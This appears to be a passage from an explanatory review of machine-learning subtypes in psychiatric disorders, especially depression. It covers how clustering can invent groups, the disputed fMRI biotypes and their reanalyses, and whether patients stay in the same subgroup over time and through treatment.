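All of these methods can return groups when none exist. Suppose the depression scores of 200 patients form a single bell curve, and a researcher asks k-means for two groups. The algorithm splits the patients at the average score. The two groups' averages lie 1.6 standard deviations apart, and the split accounts for 64% of the variation in scores. Despite these figures, there is no gap in the data, and two patients on either side of the cut may have nearly the same score. Latent class analysis has a similar weakness.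 Beijers, van Loo and colleagues (2020) note in *Investigating data-driven biological subtypes of psychiatric disorders using specification-curve analysis* that models of this family tend to find groups that differ mainly in severity.

The usual ways of choosing the number of groups do not solve the problem. The Calinski–Harabasz index, for n patients in k groups, is

CH = [B/(k − 1)] / [W/(n − k)]

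where B is the variation between groups and W the variation within them. Researchers try several values of k and keep the one with the highest index. For the bell curve split in two, the index is about 350. With one group, k − 1 is zero and the index has no value, so it can never favour the answer that there are no groups. The silhouette index has the same limitation. It compares each patient's average distance to members of the same group with the average distance to the nearest other group, and runs from −1 to 1.

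### Four separate claims

Researchers who call their subgroups "valid" may be making any of four claims, each of which needs its own test.

To test the claim that the data cluster more than a single continuous cloud would, researchers simulate many datasets from one bell-shaped cloud, with the same number of patients and the same correlations between variables as the real data. They cluster each simulated dataset and record the best value of the clustering index. If fewer than 5% of the simulated datasets do at least as well as the real data on this index, the researchers can reject the hypothesis of no clusters.

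Another claim is that the groups survive resampling. Researchers leave out some patients, repeat the analysis, and compare the new grouping with the original one. The usual measure of agreement is the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which looks at pairs of patients:

ARI = (observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how much two groupings of the same patients agree beyond chance. Its numerator is the number of pairs of patients that both groupings put together, minus the number expected by chance for groups of those sizes. Its denominator is the maximum number of pairs, taken as the average of the two groupings' pair counts, minus the same expected number. Suppose two methods each divide 100 patients into halves and agree on 80 patients. Both put the same 1,650 pairs together, chance would give about 1,213, and the maximum is 2,450, so the ARI is 437/1,237,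 or 0.35. If they agreed on 90 patients, it would be 0.64.

Groups can be stable across resamples without being real clusters. If the patients form a single elongated cloud, k-means will split it across the middle almost every time. If the cloud is round, the direction of the split is arbitrary and will change from sample to sample. Resampling therefore tests whether a split is repeatable, not whether there is a gap between the groups.

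Researchers may also claim that the groups reappear in new patients. Many test this by assigning new patients to the old groups and checking that the groups have the same profiles as before. If they assigned patients to an "anxious" group because of high anxiety scores, the new group is bound to be anxious, so only traits not used in the assignment provide evidence. A better test clusters the new patients from scratch and compares the result with the old model's assignments.

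The remaining claim is that other methods find the same groups. If a different algorithm or a different kind of measurement on the same patients produces unrelated groups, the original subgroups may still be useful, but nobody can claim they are the natural divisions of the disorder.

### Four biotypes of depression

The most debated example is Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues' *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression* (2016). They scanned people at rest with functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. They then calculated how closely activity rose and fell together in each pair of 258 brain regions, which gave about 33,000 connections per person.

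The study had 1,188 participants, including healthy people and patients used only to test classifiers. The subgroups came from 220 patients at two sites. The researchers kept the connections, fewer than 200, that correlated with at least one of the 17 symptoms on the Hamilton depression scale. They then used canonical correlation analysis (CCA) to find a weighted sum of connections and a weighted sum of symptoms that correlate with each other as strongly as possible. CCA produced two pairs of sums, one related to anhedonia (loss of pleasure) and the other to anxiety, with correlations above 0.9. Hierarchical clustering of the patients' two connectivity scores gave four "biotypes", which roughly corresponded to the combinations of high and low anxiety and anhedonia.

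As evidence for the biotypes, Drysdale and colleagues reported that classifiers distinguished patients of each biotype from healthy people with sensitivity and specificity of 82% to 93%, including in 477 people from outside the original data. Among 154 patients treated with transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), which applies magnetic pulses to the brain, response also differed by biotype.

Neither result shows that depression has four kinds. The classifiers distinguish patients from healthy people, and they could do this accurately in new people however the patients were divided. In *Canonical correlation analysis for identifying biotypes of depression*, Mihalik, Adams and Huys (2020) give another explanation for the difference in response to TMS. If connectivity in the front of the brain is related to the response, even an arbitrary division of patients by connectivity will produce groups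 that respond differently.

Drysdale and colleagues chose four groups largely because that number maximised the ratio of variation between groups to variation within them. They did not test whether the data formed a single cluster.

### The Dutch reanalysis

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated the procedure on scans of 187 Dutch people and added the missing tests. Depression alone affected 63 of them, an anxiety disorder alone 47, and both 77. Each scan yielded 37,675 connections, and the researchers kept the 150 that correlated most strongly with any of 17 symptoms. The CCA correlations were 0.99 and 0.97, and the best number of groups was three.

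The number of weights alone explains much of the 0.99 correlation. CCA had 150 weights for connections and 17 for symptoms to fit to 187 people. Even if the 150 connections had been random numbers, a regression using all of them would be expected to explain about 81% of the variance in any one symptom, a correlation of 0.90. CCA can also choose the combination of symptoms that is easiest to match, which raises the correlation further.

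Choosing the connections by their correlation with symptoms adds to the inflation and makes the standard significance test misleading. Comparing 37,675 connections with 17 symptoms requires 640,475 correlations. Even if the scans were unrelated to the symptoms, and the correlations were independent, the best 150 connections would each have a correlation of about 0.27 or more with some symptom. The standard test, which gave P < 0.0001, accounts for the number of weights but assumes that the researchers picked the 150 connections before seeing the data.

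Dinga and colleagues replaced it with a permutation test that repeats the search. They shuffled the symptom scores 1,999 times, pairing each person's scan with someone else's symptoms, and each time reselected 150 connections and reran the CCA. The shuffled data gave a correlation at least as high as the real one 64% of the time. Ten-fold cross-validation, with the connections chosen afresh in each training set, gave average correlations of 0.07 and −0.07. The problem is the same leakage that inflates supervised models.

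The evidence for distinct groups was also weak. The three-group solution had a Calinski–Harabasz index of 109 and a silhouette index of 0.34, but data simulated without subgroups gave values at least that high in 45% and 19% of simulations, respectively. Repeating the whole procedure with just one person left out changed the CCA results so much that people's positions relative to one another shifted considerably, which made the groups unstable too.

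### Limits of the reanalysis, and the reply

The Dutch sample did not closely match the original one. Drysdale and colleagues studied people in an active episode of treatment-resistant depression, whereas 30% of the Dutch sample were not depressed when scanned and another 34% had only mild depression. The Dutch participants reported their symptoms in a questionnaire, while clinicians rated the original patients. The Dutch scans also came from four sites with different average severity, so correcting for site may have removed some real effects. Dinga and colleagues say that their study was not a direct replication and that a failure to replicate in a different sample is hard to interpret. They got similar results when they left out the people who had only anxiety.

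Their permutation test also had little power. With so many weights, shuffled data typically give a correlation of about 0.99, so a real relationship could produce almost no improvement. A non-significant result therefore shows that the procedure cannot distinguish a relationship from chance, but it is weak evidence that brain connectivity and symptoms are unrelated.

Members of the original team replied later in 2019. According to Mihalik and colleagues' summary of the exchange, they reanalysed their 220 patients with a penalty on the size of the CCA weights, similar in purpose to the LASSO's. In data held out from the fitting, the typical correlation rose from about 0 without the penalty to 0.85 with it. The higher correlation supports a real link between scans and symptoms, provided that the team chose the connections separately in each training set. The correlation of about 0 means that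 the original, unpenalised method failed even in the original patients, so the milder illness in the Dutch sample cannot fully explain why it failed there.

The reply left open whether the original two scores or the four biotypes could be reproduced. Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues (2024) returned to the question with a penalised CCA in a large sample from a single site. They found three links between connectivity and symptoms, involving depressed mood, anhedonia and insomnia, and again reported four subtypes with different responses to TMS. The original study had two links, for anhedonia and anxiety, so finding four subtypes again does not show that they are the same four.

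### Six methods on the same patients

Studies of depression subtypes use different patients, scanners and questionnaires as well as different methods, so it is hard to know why their results disagree. *Comparing Data-Driven Subtypes of Depression Informed by Clinical and Neuroimaging Data* (Hannon, Jarukasemkit and colleagues, 2025) avoids most of these differences by applying six published methods, including that of Drysdale and colleagues, to the same 2,276 people with depression. The participants came from UK Biobank, a large health study of middle-aged and older adults. Two methods used symptoms and other clinical data, two used brain structure, and two used brain activity at rest. The researchers registered their plan in advance.

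The mean adjusted Rand index (ARI) between methods was 0.006. With two equal groups, that would mean two methods agreed on about 54% of patients, compared with 50% by guessing. The highest ARI for any of the 15 pairs of methods was 0.029. Four pairs agreed significantly more than chance would predict, but in a sample this large even negligible agreement can be statistically significant. Forcing all the methods to produce the same number of groups made little difference.

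Yet each method's own results were fairly consistent. Hannon and colleagues repeated the clustering on 100 random subsamples, each containing 80% of the patients, and compared each result with the grouping from the full sample. The median ARI ranged from 0.36 to 0.89 across methods.

Both results can hold because people differ in many ways at once. If one person sorts 2,276 people into tall and short, and another sorts them into rich and poor, each division will barely change when a fifth of the people leave, but height will do little to predict income. Hannon and colleagues confirmed that the inputs mattered most by swapping them between methods. Different algorithms applied to the same inputs had a mean ARI of 0.23, while the same algorithm applied to different inputs had a mean of 0.005. The groups also differed mainly on the kind of data used to form them, so groups formed from symptoms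 differed little in their brain scans, and vice versa.

The stability figures are probably too high for the methods as a whole. The researchers repeated only the clustering step and kept the processed inputs and the number of groups fixed, partly to limit computing time. For the method of Drysdale and colleagues, the researchers therefore did not repeat the selection of connections or the CCA, the steps that Dinga and colleagues found unstable.

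Hannon and colleagues also ran the algorithms on simulated data without groups. Most methods were more stable on the real data, but Ward's hierarchical clustering on two scores, the form used for the biotypes, was not significantly more stable (P = 0.34). With few inputs, every algorithm produced fairly stable groups from noise. The simulated variables were independent, whereas real measurements are usually correlated. Correlation stretches the cloud of data points, so an algorithm divides it more consistently. The methods that were more stable on the real data may therefore have been so without finding clusters.

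People in UK Biobank tend to have mild depression, and the researchers had to adapt each method to the data available. The study therefore doesn't prove that any of the six original findings was wrong. But the researchers applied all six methods to the same patients, so mild illness is a poor explanation for why their results disagreed.

### Twelve hundred ways to cluster

Even with one dataset and one kind of input, researchers must choose an algorithm, a distance measure and a rule for setting the number of groups. Beijers and colleagues tried 1,200 combinations of these choices on the levels of 31 blood proteins in 688 Dutch patients with depression. This approach, called specification-curve analysis, shows whether a finding depends on a particular set of choices.

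After the researchers discarded groups containing 1% of patients or fewer, 60% of the 1,200 analyses found a single group, 14% found two, and the rest found three to 15 or failed to run. The number of groups depended largely on the algorithm. Three versions of hierarchical clustering always found one group, but k-means did so in only 5 of 150 analyses, so a team that happened to choose k-means would almost certainly have reported subtypes. The two most common two-group solutions placed only 57% of patients in matching groups.

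The researchers compared the full set of results with those from 500 datasets in which they had drawn each protein's values at random, independently of the other proteins. No number of groups appeared more often in the real data than in the random data.

This study also shows how hard it is to detect groups that do exist. When Beijers and colleagues simulated data with two well-separated groups, 65.5% of the analyses found the correct number, and with ten groups 25.4% did. After the researchers added outliers, irrelevant variables and overlap between the groups, these figures fell to 19.1% and 0.9%. Adding 426 healthy people to the patients did not produce two groups, even though the researchers had chosen the 31 proteins because their levels differ on average between depressed and healthy people. Two populations can differ on average while overlapping so much that no algorithm can separate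 them, so failing to find clusters does not prove that all patients have the same illness.

### Subtypes reported since 2024

Some recent studies have tried to meet these objections. In *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety*, Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used 41 measures of six brain circuits, chosen from earlier research instead of by their correlation with symptoms. They scanned 801 patients, 95% of them unmedicated, at rest and during tasks, and found six biotypes.

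In *Generalizable stratification based on thalamo–somatomotor functional connectivity predicts responses to antidepressants*, Kashiwagi, Tokuda and colleagues (2025) used two Japanese datasets from different hospitals, with 138 and 179 patients. They considered only brain connections that help distinguish depressed from healthy people. Their final model uses three connections between the thalamus, which relays signals to the cortex, and a region that processes touch.

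In *Brain contrastive modeling reveals depression subtypes with distinct treatment response and progression*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on scans of 1,590 Chinese patients and 1,308 healthy people to separate features specific to depression from those the two groups share. K-means clustering of the depression-specific features gave two subtypes.

| Study | Against a single cloud | Resampling | New patients | Other methods |
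|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tozzi and colleagues | Silhouette 0.065, P = 0.016 | ARI above 0.75 without one patient, 0.35 without a fifth of them | Similar profiles in each half of the sample | No other algorithm among the main checks |
| Kashiwagi and colleagues | No test reported | Subsamples of 90% used to choose the inputs | Significant agreement between the two datasets | No other algorithm reported for the final subtypes |
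| Zheng and colleagues | No test reported | ARI 0.67 higher than that of a rival method | Two subtypes again in a second dataset | Over 99% agreement between three algorithms on the same learned features |

Of the three teams, only Tozzi and colleagues reported a test against a single cloud, using the procedure Dinga and colleagues had proposed. Their silhouette index of 0.065 was significant, whereas the 0.34 in the Dutch reanalysis was not, because a single cloud gives much lower values with 41 measures than with two. Researchers therefore need to know what value a single cloud would produce before they can interpret an index. Still, 0.065 is close to zero, so the six biotypes overlap heavily. The ARI of 0.35 means that many patients would change group if a fifth of the sample had not taken part. The test was also significant for every solution with five or more groups, so it doesn't support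 six over five or seven. Tozzi and colleagues chose six partly because one of the resulting groups matched their theory, and that group has only 15 patients.

Kashiwagi and colleagues used the most convincing method to measure whether subgroups reappear. They trained a model on each dataset, used it to assign the patients in the other to subtypes, and compared those assignments with the other dataset's own clusters. Both datasets led independently to the same three connections. However, the team had already searched 30 sets of candidate connections, and different numbers of connections within each, for the combination that gave the best agreement between these same two datasets, so that combination will look better in them than it would in a third. The subtypes also differ mainly in the average strength of the three connections, which runs from strongly negative to strongly positive, so they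 could equally be sections of a continuous scale. The team is now collecting new data from patients on several treatments.

Zheng and colleagues have by far the most patients, and they repeated the whole analysis on a second dataset of 1,248. They again found two subtypes, but the subtypes' brain patterns did not fully match those in the original data. In the original data, subtype 1 had more activity than healthy people in the middle occipital area, at the back of the brain, and in parts of the temporal lobes. In the second dataset, it had less activity than healthy people in middle occipital and temporal areas. The researchers consider the patterns consistent because the two subtypes differed from each other in the same networks.

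The near-perfect agreement between algorithms is less impressive because all three used features from the same neural network, and Hannon and colleagues found that the inputs matter more than the algorithm. When Zheng and colleagues removed one region, the medial prefrontal cortex, from the scans, the ARI with the original grouping fell to 0.008. They interpret this as a sign that the region is decisive for telling the subtypes apart, but it also means that patients' labels depend almost entirely on one part of the scan. The subtypes contained 802 and 788 patients, and k-means would also produce nearly equal halves from a single symmetrical cloud of data points.

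Research on other disorders has fewer tests of this kind. Zhang, Haim-Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *PTSD subtypes and their underlying neural biomarkers*, reviewed brain-imaging studies of post-traumatic stress disorder and found nine that learned subtypes from the data. Each had fewer than 200 participants, and only two tested their subtypes on separate sites or samples. The studies found two to four groups and disagreed on which features distinguished them.

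### Groups or continuous scores

Dinga and colleagues argue that psychiatry may not need distinct groups. If the two connectivity scores in the biotype study predict the response to TMS, a model can use the scores directly. Sorting patients into biotypes first loses information, because everyone in a biotype gets the same prediction. A small change in a patient's scores could move them into another biotype and change their predicted chance of response from 80% to 20%. Mihalik and colleagues add that researchers can settle the question for any treatment by testing whether groups or scores predict outcomes better.

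Doctors still need a cut-off for deciding whether to offer a treatment. For blood pressure, they treat people above a certain level without assuming that those people are a distinct kind of patient, and the level changes as evidence accumulates. A clustering algorithm draws the boundaries that make its groups most compact. It does not use data on outcomes, which are needed to find the threshold at which treatment becomes worthwhile.

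## Whether patients stay in the same subgroup over time and through treatment

A subgroup found by machine learning can reappear across datasets even as individual patients move in and out of it. Researchers who cluster a clinic's patients in January and again in July might find an "anxious" group of the same size both times, made up mostly of different people. A psychiatrist who uses the subgroup to choose a drug the patient will take for years needs to know whether the patient will stay in it.

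### Three reasons a label changes

One reason patients change subgroup is measurement error. Someone who circles 2 instead of 1 on a few questionnaire items, or who moves in the scanner, may be assigned to another subgroup even though their illness has not changed.

Another is real change. A patient who was sleepless and agitated in March may be merely tired in June.

The meaning of a subgroup can also change. Suppose that in March an algorithm separates out a group of patients who sleep badly. By June a sedating drug has helped nearly all of them to sleep, and the same algorithm now divides the patients by appetite instead. If the researchers keep the old subgroup names, a table of who "moved" compares a grouping by sleep with a grouping by appetite.

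Error alone produces more movement than most people expect. Take a disorder with two equally common subgroups and a test that assigns the right one 85% of the time. A patient who has not changed gets the same label twice if both results are right (0.85 × 0.85 = 72.25%) or both are wrong (0.15 × 0.15 = 2.25%), which adds up to 74.5%. Tossing a coin would give the same label twice 50% of the time. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

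κ = (observed − chance)/(1 − chance) = (0.745 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.49

This test therefore gives a different label to one in four patients who have not changed. For comparison, the four-year study *Prevalence and diagnostic stability of ADHD and ODD in Turkish children* reports that the diagnosis of attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had a kappa of 0.84 between the first two waves of assessment and 0.62 between the first and the fourth.

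Classification errors affect small subgroups most. If 3% of patients belong to a subgroup and the test is right 97% of the time for both members and non-members, half of the people it puts in the subgroup do not belong there. On a second test, half of those labelled the first time lose the label, even though no patient has actually changed subgroup.

### Telling error from change

Researchers can measure the error by testing patients twice, perhaps a week apart, so that the illness has no time to change, and keeping treatment the same. If 74.5% of patients get the same label both times, and the two subgroups are equally common and equally easy to recognise, then c² + (1 − c)² = 0.745, where c is the accuracy, so the accuracy is 85%.

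They can then test the patients again after six months. A patient who has really moved to the other subgroup still gets the old label 25.5% of the time, by error. If 69.6% of patients keep their label, the share s who truly stayed solves

0.745s + 0.255(1 − s) = 0.696

which gives 90%. Nearly a third of the labels changed, but only a tenth of the patients did.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that one wrong result does not make the next more likely. When that is true, repeating the test helps a great deal, because the majority label from three tests is right 94% of the time. But errors often recur. For example, a patient whose arthritis causes fatigue may score as having "somatic" depression every time. Good agreement between repeat tests therefore shows that a label is repeatable, not that it is right.

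Latent transition analysis does the same correction with many symptoms and several subgroups. It extends latent class analysis to repeated measurements. For symptoms y₁ at the first assessment and y₂ at the second, the model is

P(y₁, y₂) = Σ π(a) × τ(a, b) × P(y₁ | a) × P(y₂ | b)

where the sum runs over every pair of classes a and b. Here π(a) is the share of patients who start in class a, τ(a, b) is the chance that a patient in class a is in class b at the next assessment, and P(y | a) is the chance of a set of symptoms in class a. Because the model allows members of the same class to report different symptoms, a small change in answers need not count as a move. A hidden Markov model has the same structure and usually covers more assessments.

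Estimates of how many patients stay in a class are less reliable when the class is small. *Predictors and Changes in Paternal Perinatal Depression Profiles* followed 1,027 men from their partner's pregnancy to eight weeks after the birth. Men in the "not depressed" class had an estimated 88% chance of staying there, compared with 34% for men in the "depressive" class. The depressive class had 30 members, so the 34% corresponds to about ten men.

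To test whether the classes keep their meaning over time, researchers fit the model twice, once letting each class's symptom probabilities differ between assessments and once holding them equal. If the version with equal probabilities fits nearly as well, the classes mean the same thing at each assessment (measurement invariance), and the transition probabilities describe movement between fixed categories.

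### A year of recurrent depression

*Identifying depression subtypes and investigating their consistency and transitions* (Oetzmann, Cummins and colleagues, 2025) applied these methods to RADAR-MDD, a study of people with recurrent depression in Britain, the Netherlands and Spain. The 619 participants had all been depressed within the previous two years, but some were well when they joined. They filled in a symptom questionnaire every three months. The researchers used 14 of its items, covering the core symptoms of depression, and counted a symptom as present if a participant scored it 2 or 3 out of 3.

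The best model had four classes: severe with decreased appetite (12% of participants), severe with increased appetite (12%), moderate (36%) and low (39%). Separate analyses at six and twelve months produced the same four classes.

The test of invariance also supported the classes, although one published figure seems to be wrong. The freer model estimates 112 extra numbers, one for each of 14 symptoms in four classes at two further assessments. Oetzmann and colleagues report a test statistic of 59.2 and P = 0.999. But their reported difference in AIC, a measure that adds two penalty points for each estimated number, implies a statistic of about 118, twice as large, which gives a P value of about 0.32. The test still supports the classes, since chance alone would give a statistic of about 112, but the assessments match about as well as chance variation would predict, not almost perfectly.

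They estimated movement between classes in three steps. First, they fitted the classes, keeping each class's symptom probabilities the same at every assessment. Next, they assigned each person to the most likely class and calculated how often such assignments are wrong. Finally, they estimated the transitions, accounting for those error rates. This required complete data at all three assessments, which 432 people had.

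| Movement | Interval | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate | 0 to 6 months | 22% |
| Severe with increased appetite to moderate | 0 to 6 months | 17% |
| Moderate to low | 6 to 12 months | 25% |
| Severe with increased appetite to low | 6 to 12 months | 22% |
| From one severe class to the other | Either | Under 15% |
| Stayed in low | 6 to 12 months | 81% |
| Stayed in severe with increased appetite | One six-month interval | 61% |

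The 81% must be for the second half of the year, because 22% of the low class had moved to the moderate class in the first half. People were more likely to stay in their class than to move to any other. Whether that is stable enough depends on what the classes are used for. If 61% of the class with increased appetite stayed in it in each half-year, only about 37% would have stayed for the whole year.

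It was mostly severity that persisted. The moderate and low classes differ from the severe ones in how many symptoms people have, and most of the larger moves between classes were toward more or fewer symptoms. A clinician could get nearly the same information from the total score. Only the two severe classes differ from each other in symptom pattern rather than severity. Oetzmann and colleagues found no significant differences between these two in age, sex, family history, trauma, other illnesses or medication, but with 53 and 30 people in the classes, they could have missed quite large ones. People rarely moved between the two severe classes, which is the study's best evidence that a symptom pattern, as distinct from its severity, lasts for months.

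### Sleep and activity in the same people

Participants in RADAR-MDD also wore a Fitbit wristband. *Sleep and Activity Patterns in Depression From Wearable Data* (Oetzmann, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) clustered summaries of the week before each three-monthly questionnaire, using 2,030 weeks of sleep data from 490 people and 1,748 weeks of activity data from 472. It found three levels of activity (high, light and low) and four patterns of sleep. "Efficient early sleepers" fell asleep at about 23:40, and "variable late sleepers" at about 01:20, varying by around two hours from night to night. The variable late sleepers were also more depressed, with an average score of 38 against 27 for the efficient early sleepers.

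A hidden Markov model estimated how likely people were to change groups from one assessment to the next. People in the high and low activity groups had about a 26% chance of moving to the light group, and the chance of moving between high and low was about 15%. If the 15% applies in both directions, about 59% of people in the high and low groups stayed where they were. Among variable late sleepers, 31% became efficient late sleepers three months later. In every group, staying was more likely than any single move.

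The researchers suggest that the groups reflect lasting traits, but the evidence for this is modest. People were in the same group three months later 59% of the time. That is well above the quarter to a third expected by chance, but it means about four in ten had changed group. The most common moves were from an extreme group towards a middle one. The researchers say this may partly be regression to the mean, since an unusually inactive week tends to be followed by a more ordinary one whether or not the depression changes. The differences between some groups are also small. For example, "disrupted sleepers" spent 9.8% of their time in bed awake, compared with 7.6% for efficient early sleepers.

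Participants wore the wristbands throughout, so the same data could partly answer the question. Comparing each participant's labels from two adjacent weeks would show how often they change before a depression has had much time to lift. The team has not yet tested the groups in another cohort.

### An EEG classifier retested after one and two years

The same problem affects algorithms that assign people to a diagnosis instead of a learned subgroup. Schofield, Wilkie and colleagues (2026), in *Digital health technologies for adults with ADHD*, describe a model that distinguishes adults with ADHD from healthy people using electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Its developers tested the same people again after 12 and 24 months, and the intraclass correlation was 0.623.

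An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in a measurement that comes from lasting differences between people, as opposed to differences between one person's own results:

ICC = variance between people/(variance between people + variance within people)

*Reliability and state-dependency of EEG connectivity, complexity and network characteristics* classes reliability values from 0.50 to 0.75 as moderate and those above 0.90 as excellent. Schofield and colleagues point out that at 0.623, some people's classification changes between visits.

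The study had 181 adults with ADHD and 147 healthy controls. At the two retests, the model still identified 72% and 76% of the patients, but its specificity fell to 64% and 67%, from between 71% and 77% at the start. Accuracy in each session shows only this small decline, not that some individuals were classified differently from one session to the next.

If the model's errors were independent from one visit to the next, a classifier of this accuracy would produce a correlation of only 0.2 to 0.3. The observed correlation is higher, which suggests that many of the errors repeat, with the same healthy people classified as patients each time. Averaging several recordings would reduce the independent errors but not the repeated ones.

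EEG can give repeatable measurements. *Test‐Retest Reliability of Single Spectral Power and Spectral Power Ratios* reports an intraclass correlation of 0.93 over three sessions for the strength of the alpha rhythm at the front of the head. A classifier that uses repeatable measurements can still put the same person in different subgroups at different times, because it may also use less repeatable ones, and because a small shift can move someone near the dividing line across it.

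Developers rarely check whether patients stay in the same subgroup. Schofield and colleagues found that 4 of 34 observational studies of tools meant to support the diagnosis or management of adult ADHD had used the tool on the same people more than once. Of 18 observational studies of stand-alone diagnostic tools, 15 had not done so.

### Subgroups during acute treatment

Subgroups defined by symptoms will lose members as patients recover. *Changes in depression subtypes for women during treatment with citalopram* used data on 755 women from Sequenced Treatment Alternatives to Relieve Depression, a large American trial that started everyone on the same antidepressant. It found four subtypes at the start and four at week 12. A companion analysis, *Functional Impairment and Changes in Depression Subtypes for Women*, estimated that 67% of women with normal or significantly impaired daily functioning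 would move to a "symptom resolution" subtype by week 12, compared with 60% of women with major impairment. For women with major impairment who began in a severe, agitated subtype, the estimate was 4%.

Here the initial label was informative even though most women did not keep it. One of the week 12 categories could hardly have existed at the start, since people had to be depressed to enter the trial. For these reasons, a simple count of how many women stayed in their subtype would mean little.

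Psychotherapy data are more detailed because some services measure symptoms at every session. Catarino, Fawcett and colleagues (2022), in *Refining our understanding of depressive states and state transitions*, fitted a hidden Markov model to the PHQ-9 questionnaires of 9,891 patients in England who had cognitive behavioural therapy by typed online conversation. They chose a model with seven states, two of which had similar overall severity but different symptoms. The worst symptoms were low mood, tiredness and low self-esteem in the "cognitive" state, and poor sleep, tiredness and changes in appetite in the "somatic" state.

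Patients seldom moved between the cognitive and somatic states. They tended either to stay in the same state or to move directly to a milder one. About a quarter of those who started in the cognitive state were still there at the end of therapy, compared with about half of those who started in the somatic state. Patients who started in the somatic state were also less likely to improve. This suggests that symptom type can persist while severity changes, as it would in a useful subgroup.

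Some of this persistence may have other causes. The researchers counted patients who left therapy as remaining in their last state, and about a third of those who began in the somatic state attended fewer than two sessions, compared with 27% in the cognitive state. Patients who left early may therefore account for much of the half counted as staying. The somatic group also included more people with long-term physical illnesses, which cause tiredness and poor sleep whether or not the depression improves.

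The probability of staying in a subgroup also depends partly on how finely the researchers divide the patients. The statistical criterion favoured 14 states, but Catarino and colleagues chose seven because several of the 14 differed only by small steps in severity. When neighbouring states are merged, a patient who moves between them counts as staying in the same state. These probabilities are therefore not directly comparable between studies with different numbers of groups.

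### Seven courses of response

Paul, Andlauer and colleagues (2019), in *Treatment response classes in major depressive disorder identified by model-based clustering*, avoided the problem of changing symptoms by grouping patients according to how their symptoms changed. Clinicians had rated the depression of 834 inpatients from hospitals in and around southern Bavaria and Switzerland, weekly for six weeks and then every two weeks until discharge or week 16. The model fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the scores in each class, so the classes essentially differ in how fast patients improved. Seven classes fitted best. In the fastest, patients were discharged after 4.9 weeks on average and 94% were in remission. Patients in the slowest class showed practically no improvement in 16 weeks.

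The researchers then applied the model to 236 later patients from the same study and to 809 people in GENDEP, a 12-week multicentre trial comparing the antidepressants escitalopram and nortriptyline. In both groups, the typical course in each class closely resembled the original, except for one volatile class in GENDEP. This is weak evidence, because the model had assigned people to classes using the same scores that make up those courses. The share of patients in each class is more informative. These shares matched the original in the later patients, but GENDEP had fewer fast responders and more slow ones. Another analysis of GENDEP, using a different rating scale, found nine classes.

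A response class describes how one episode went under one style of treatment. In the Bavarian and Swiss hospitals, doctors could change drugs freely, so the class reflects their decisions as well as the patient's illness. In GENDEP, patients who had not improved enough within eight weeks could switch to the other drug, so one person's course may contain a failure and a success. The class therefore cannot show whether the same patient would respond equally fast to the next drug or in the next episode.

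Doctors also don't know a patient's class early in treatment, when they need it. Fifty measures recorded at the start, such as personality scores, the length of the episode and stressful life events, explained 13% of the variation in the speed of improvement by class. Adding whether the patient had improved by at least a quarter after two weeks raised this to 20%. Classes assigned from the first two weeks of scores correlated at about 0.5 with the final classes. By week 8 the correlation was at least 0.96 in the hospital patients and 0.77 in GENDEP, but by then most of the acute treatment was over.

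### After response, after a failed drug and in maintenance

A subgroup found in acute illness may no longer apply after recovery, since recovered patients have few symptoms left to classify. Researchers often form new groups instead. *Factors influencing the tendency of residual symptoms in patients with depressive disorders* followed 428 patients for six months after acute treatment and found four courses. Remaining symptoms almost disappeared in 39% of patients, began at a higher level and declined in another 39%, were mild and declined in 15%, and stayed much the same in 6%. Because these groups come from the follow-up scores, they cannot show whether a label from the acute phase would still apply. To test that, researchers would have to label each patient before treatment, after response and again during maintenance, using the same model each time.

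The mix of subgroups can also shift after a first drug, even if no patient changes subgroup, because the patients who still need treatment are those the drug didn't help. Suppose two subgroups are equally common, and the drug works for 60% of one and 30% of the other. The first subgroup then makes up 36% of the patients who still need treatment, and the second 64%. A model that learned its subgroups from people starting their first drug could therefore be wrong about how common each subgroup is among people starting their second.

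Treatment can also change the marker directly. Mirtazapine and antipsychotics can cause weight gain, and the most common antidepressants can cause nausea and loss of appetite. Two thirds of the RADAR-MDD participants were taking an antidepressant at the start, so some of those in the class with increased appetite may have been placed there because of their medication. The study found no significant difference in drug use between the two severe classes, but it did not record doses or all the other medicines that affect weight. Catarino and colleagues raise the same possibility for the somatic state, in which patients were more likely to be taking psychiatric medication.

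Tozzi and colleagues mostly studied people who were taking no medication when they defined their six brain-circuit biotypes. This keeps drug effects out of the grouping, but it does not show which biotype a patient would have after two months on a drug. A placebo-controlled trial that measures the marker before and after treatment can show this and separate the drug's effect from other causes of change. If 30% of patients on placebo change subgroup and 45% of those on the drug do, the 30% reflects error and the natural course of the illness, and the drug accounts for the extra 15 points.

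Psychosis and bipolar disorder need separate studies of subgroup stability, because RADAR-MDD excluded people with a history of either and Paul and colleagues left out 175 patients with bipolar depression. In bipolar disorder, a lasting subgroup would have to be recognisable in depression, in mania and in the periods between. *Group Cognitive Behavioral Analysis System of Psychotherapy (CBASP)*, a pilot study in bipolar depression, found two courses during group therapy. About half the patients began with moderate to severe depression and improved, while the other half began with severe depression and stayed severely depressed. The pilot covered one round of therapy in one phase of the illness and did not test whether the same people would form a group in another phase. A comparable study in psychosis would assign patients to subgroups in a first episode, again in remission and again after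 a relapse, while tracking the antipsychotics they took.

### When a subgroup has to last

To be clinically useful, a subgroup label has to last about as long as the decision that depends on it. Stability alone does not show whether a label is useful, though some researchers treat it as proof that a subgroup is real and treat instability as proof that it is not. Chronic severity, for example, is stable but adds little to a questionnaire score. Early improvement exists only for the first weeks of treatment, yet it was among the stronger predictors in the study by Paul and colleagues.

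A subgroup label can lose most of its value when patients change subgroup. Suppose one drug works for 60% of subgroup A and 40% of subgroup B, and another drug does the reverse. If doctors ignore the subgroups, half their patients respond. If they choose drugs using a fresh label that is right 85% of the time, 57% respond. If 40% of patients have changed subgroup since the test, the old label is right only 57% of the time, and 51.4% of patients respond.

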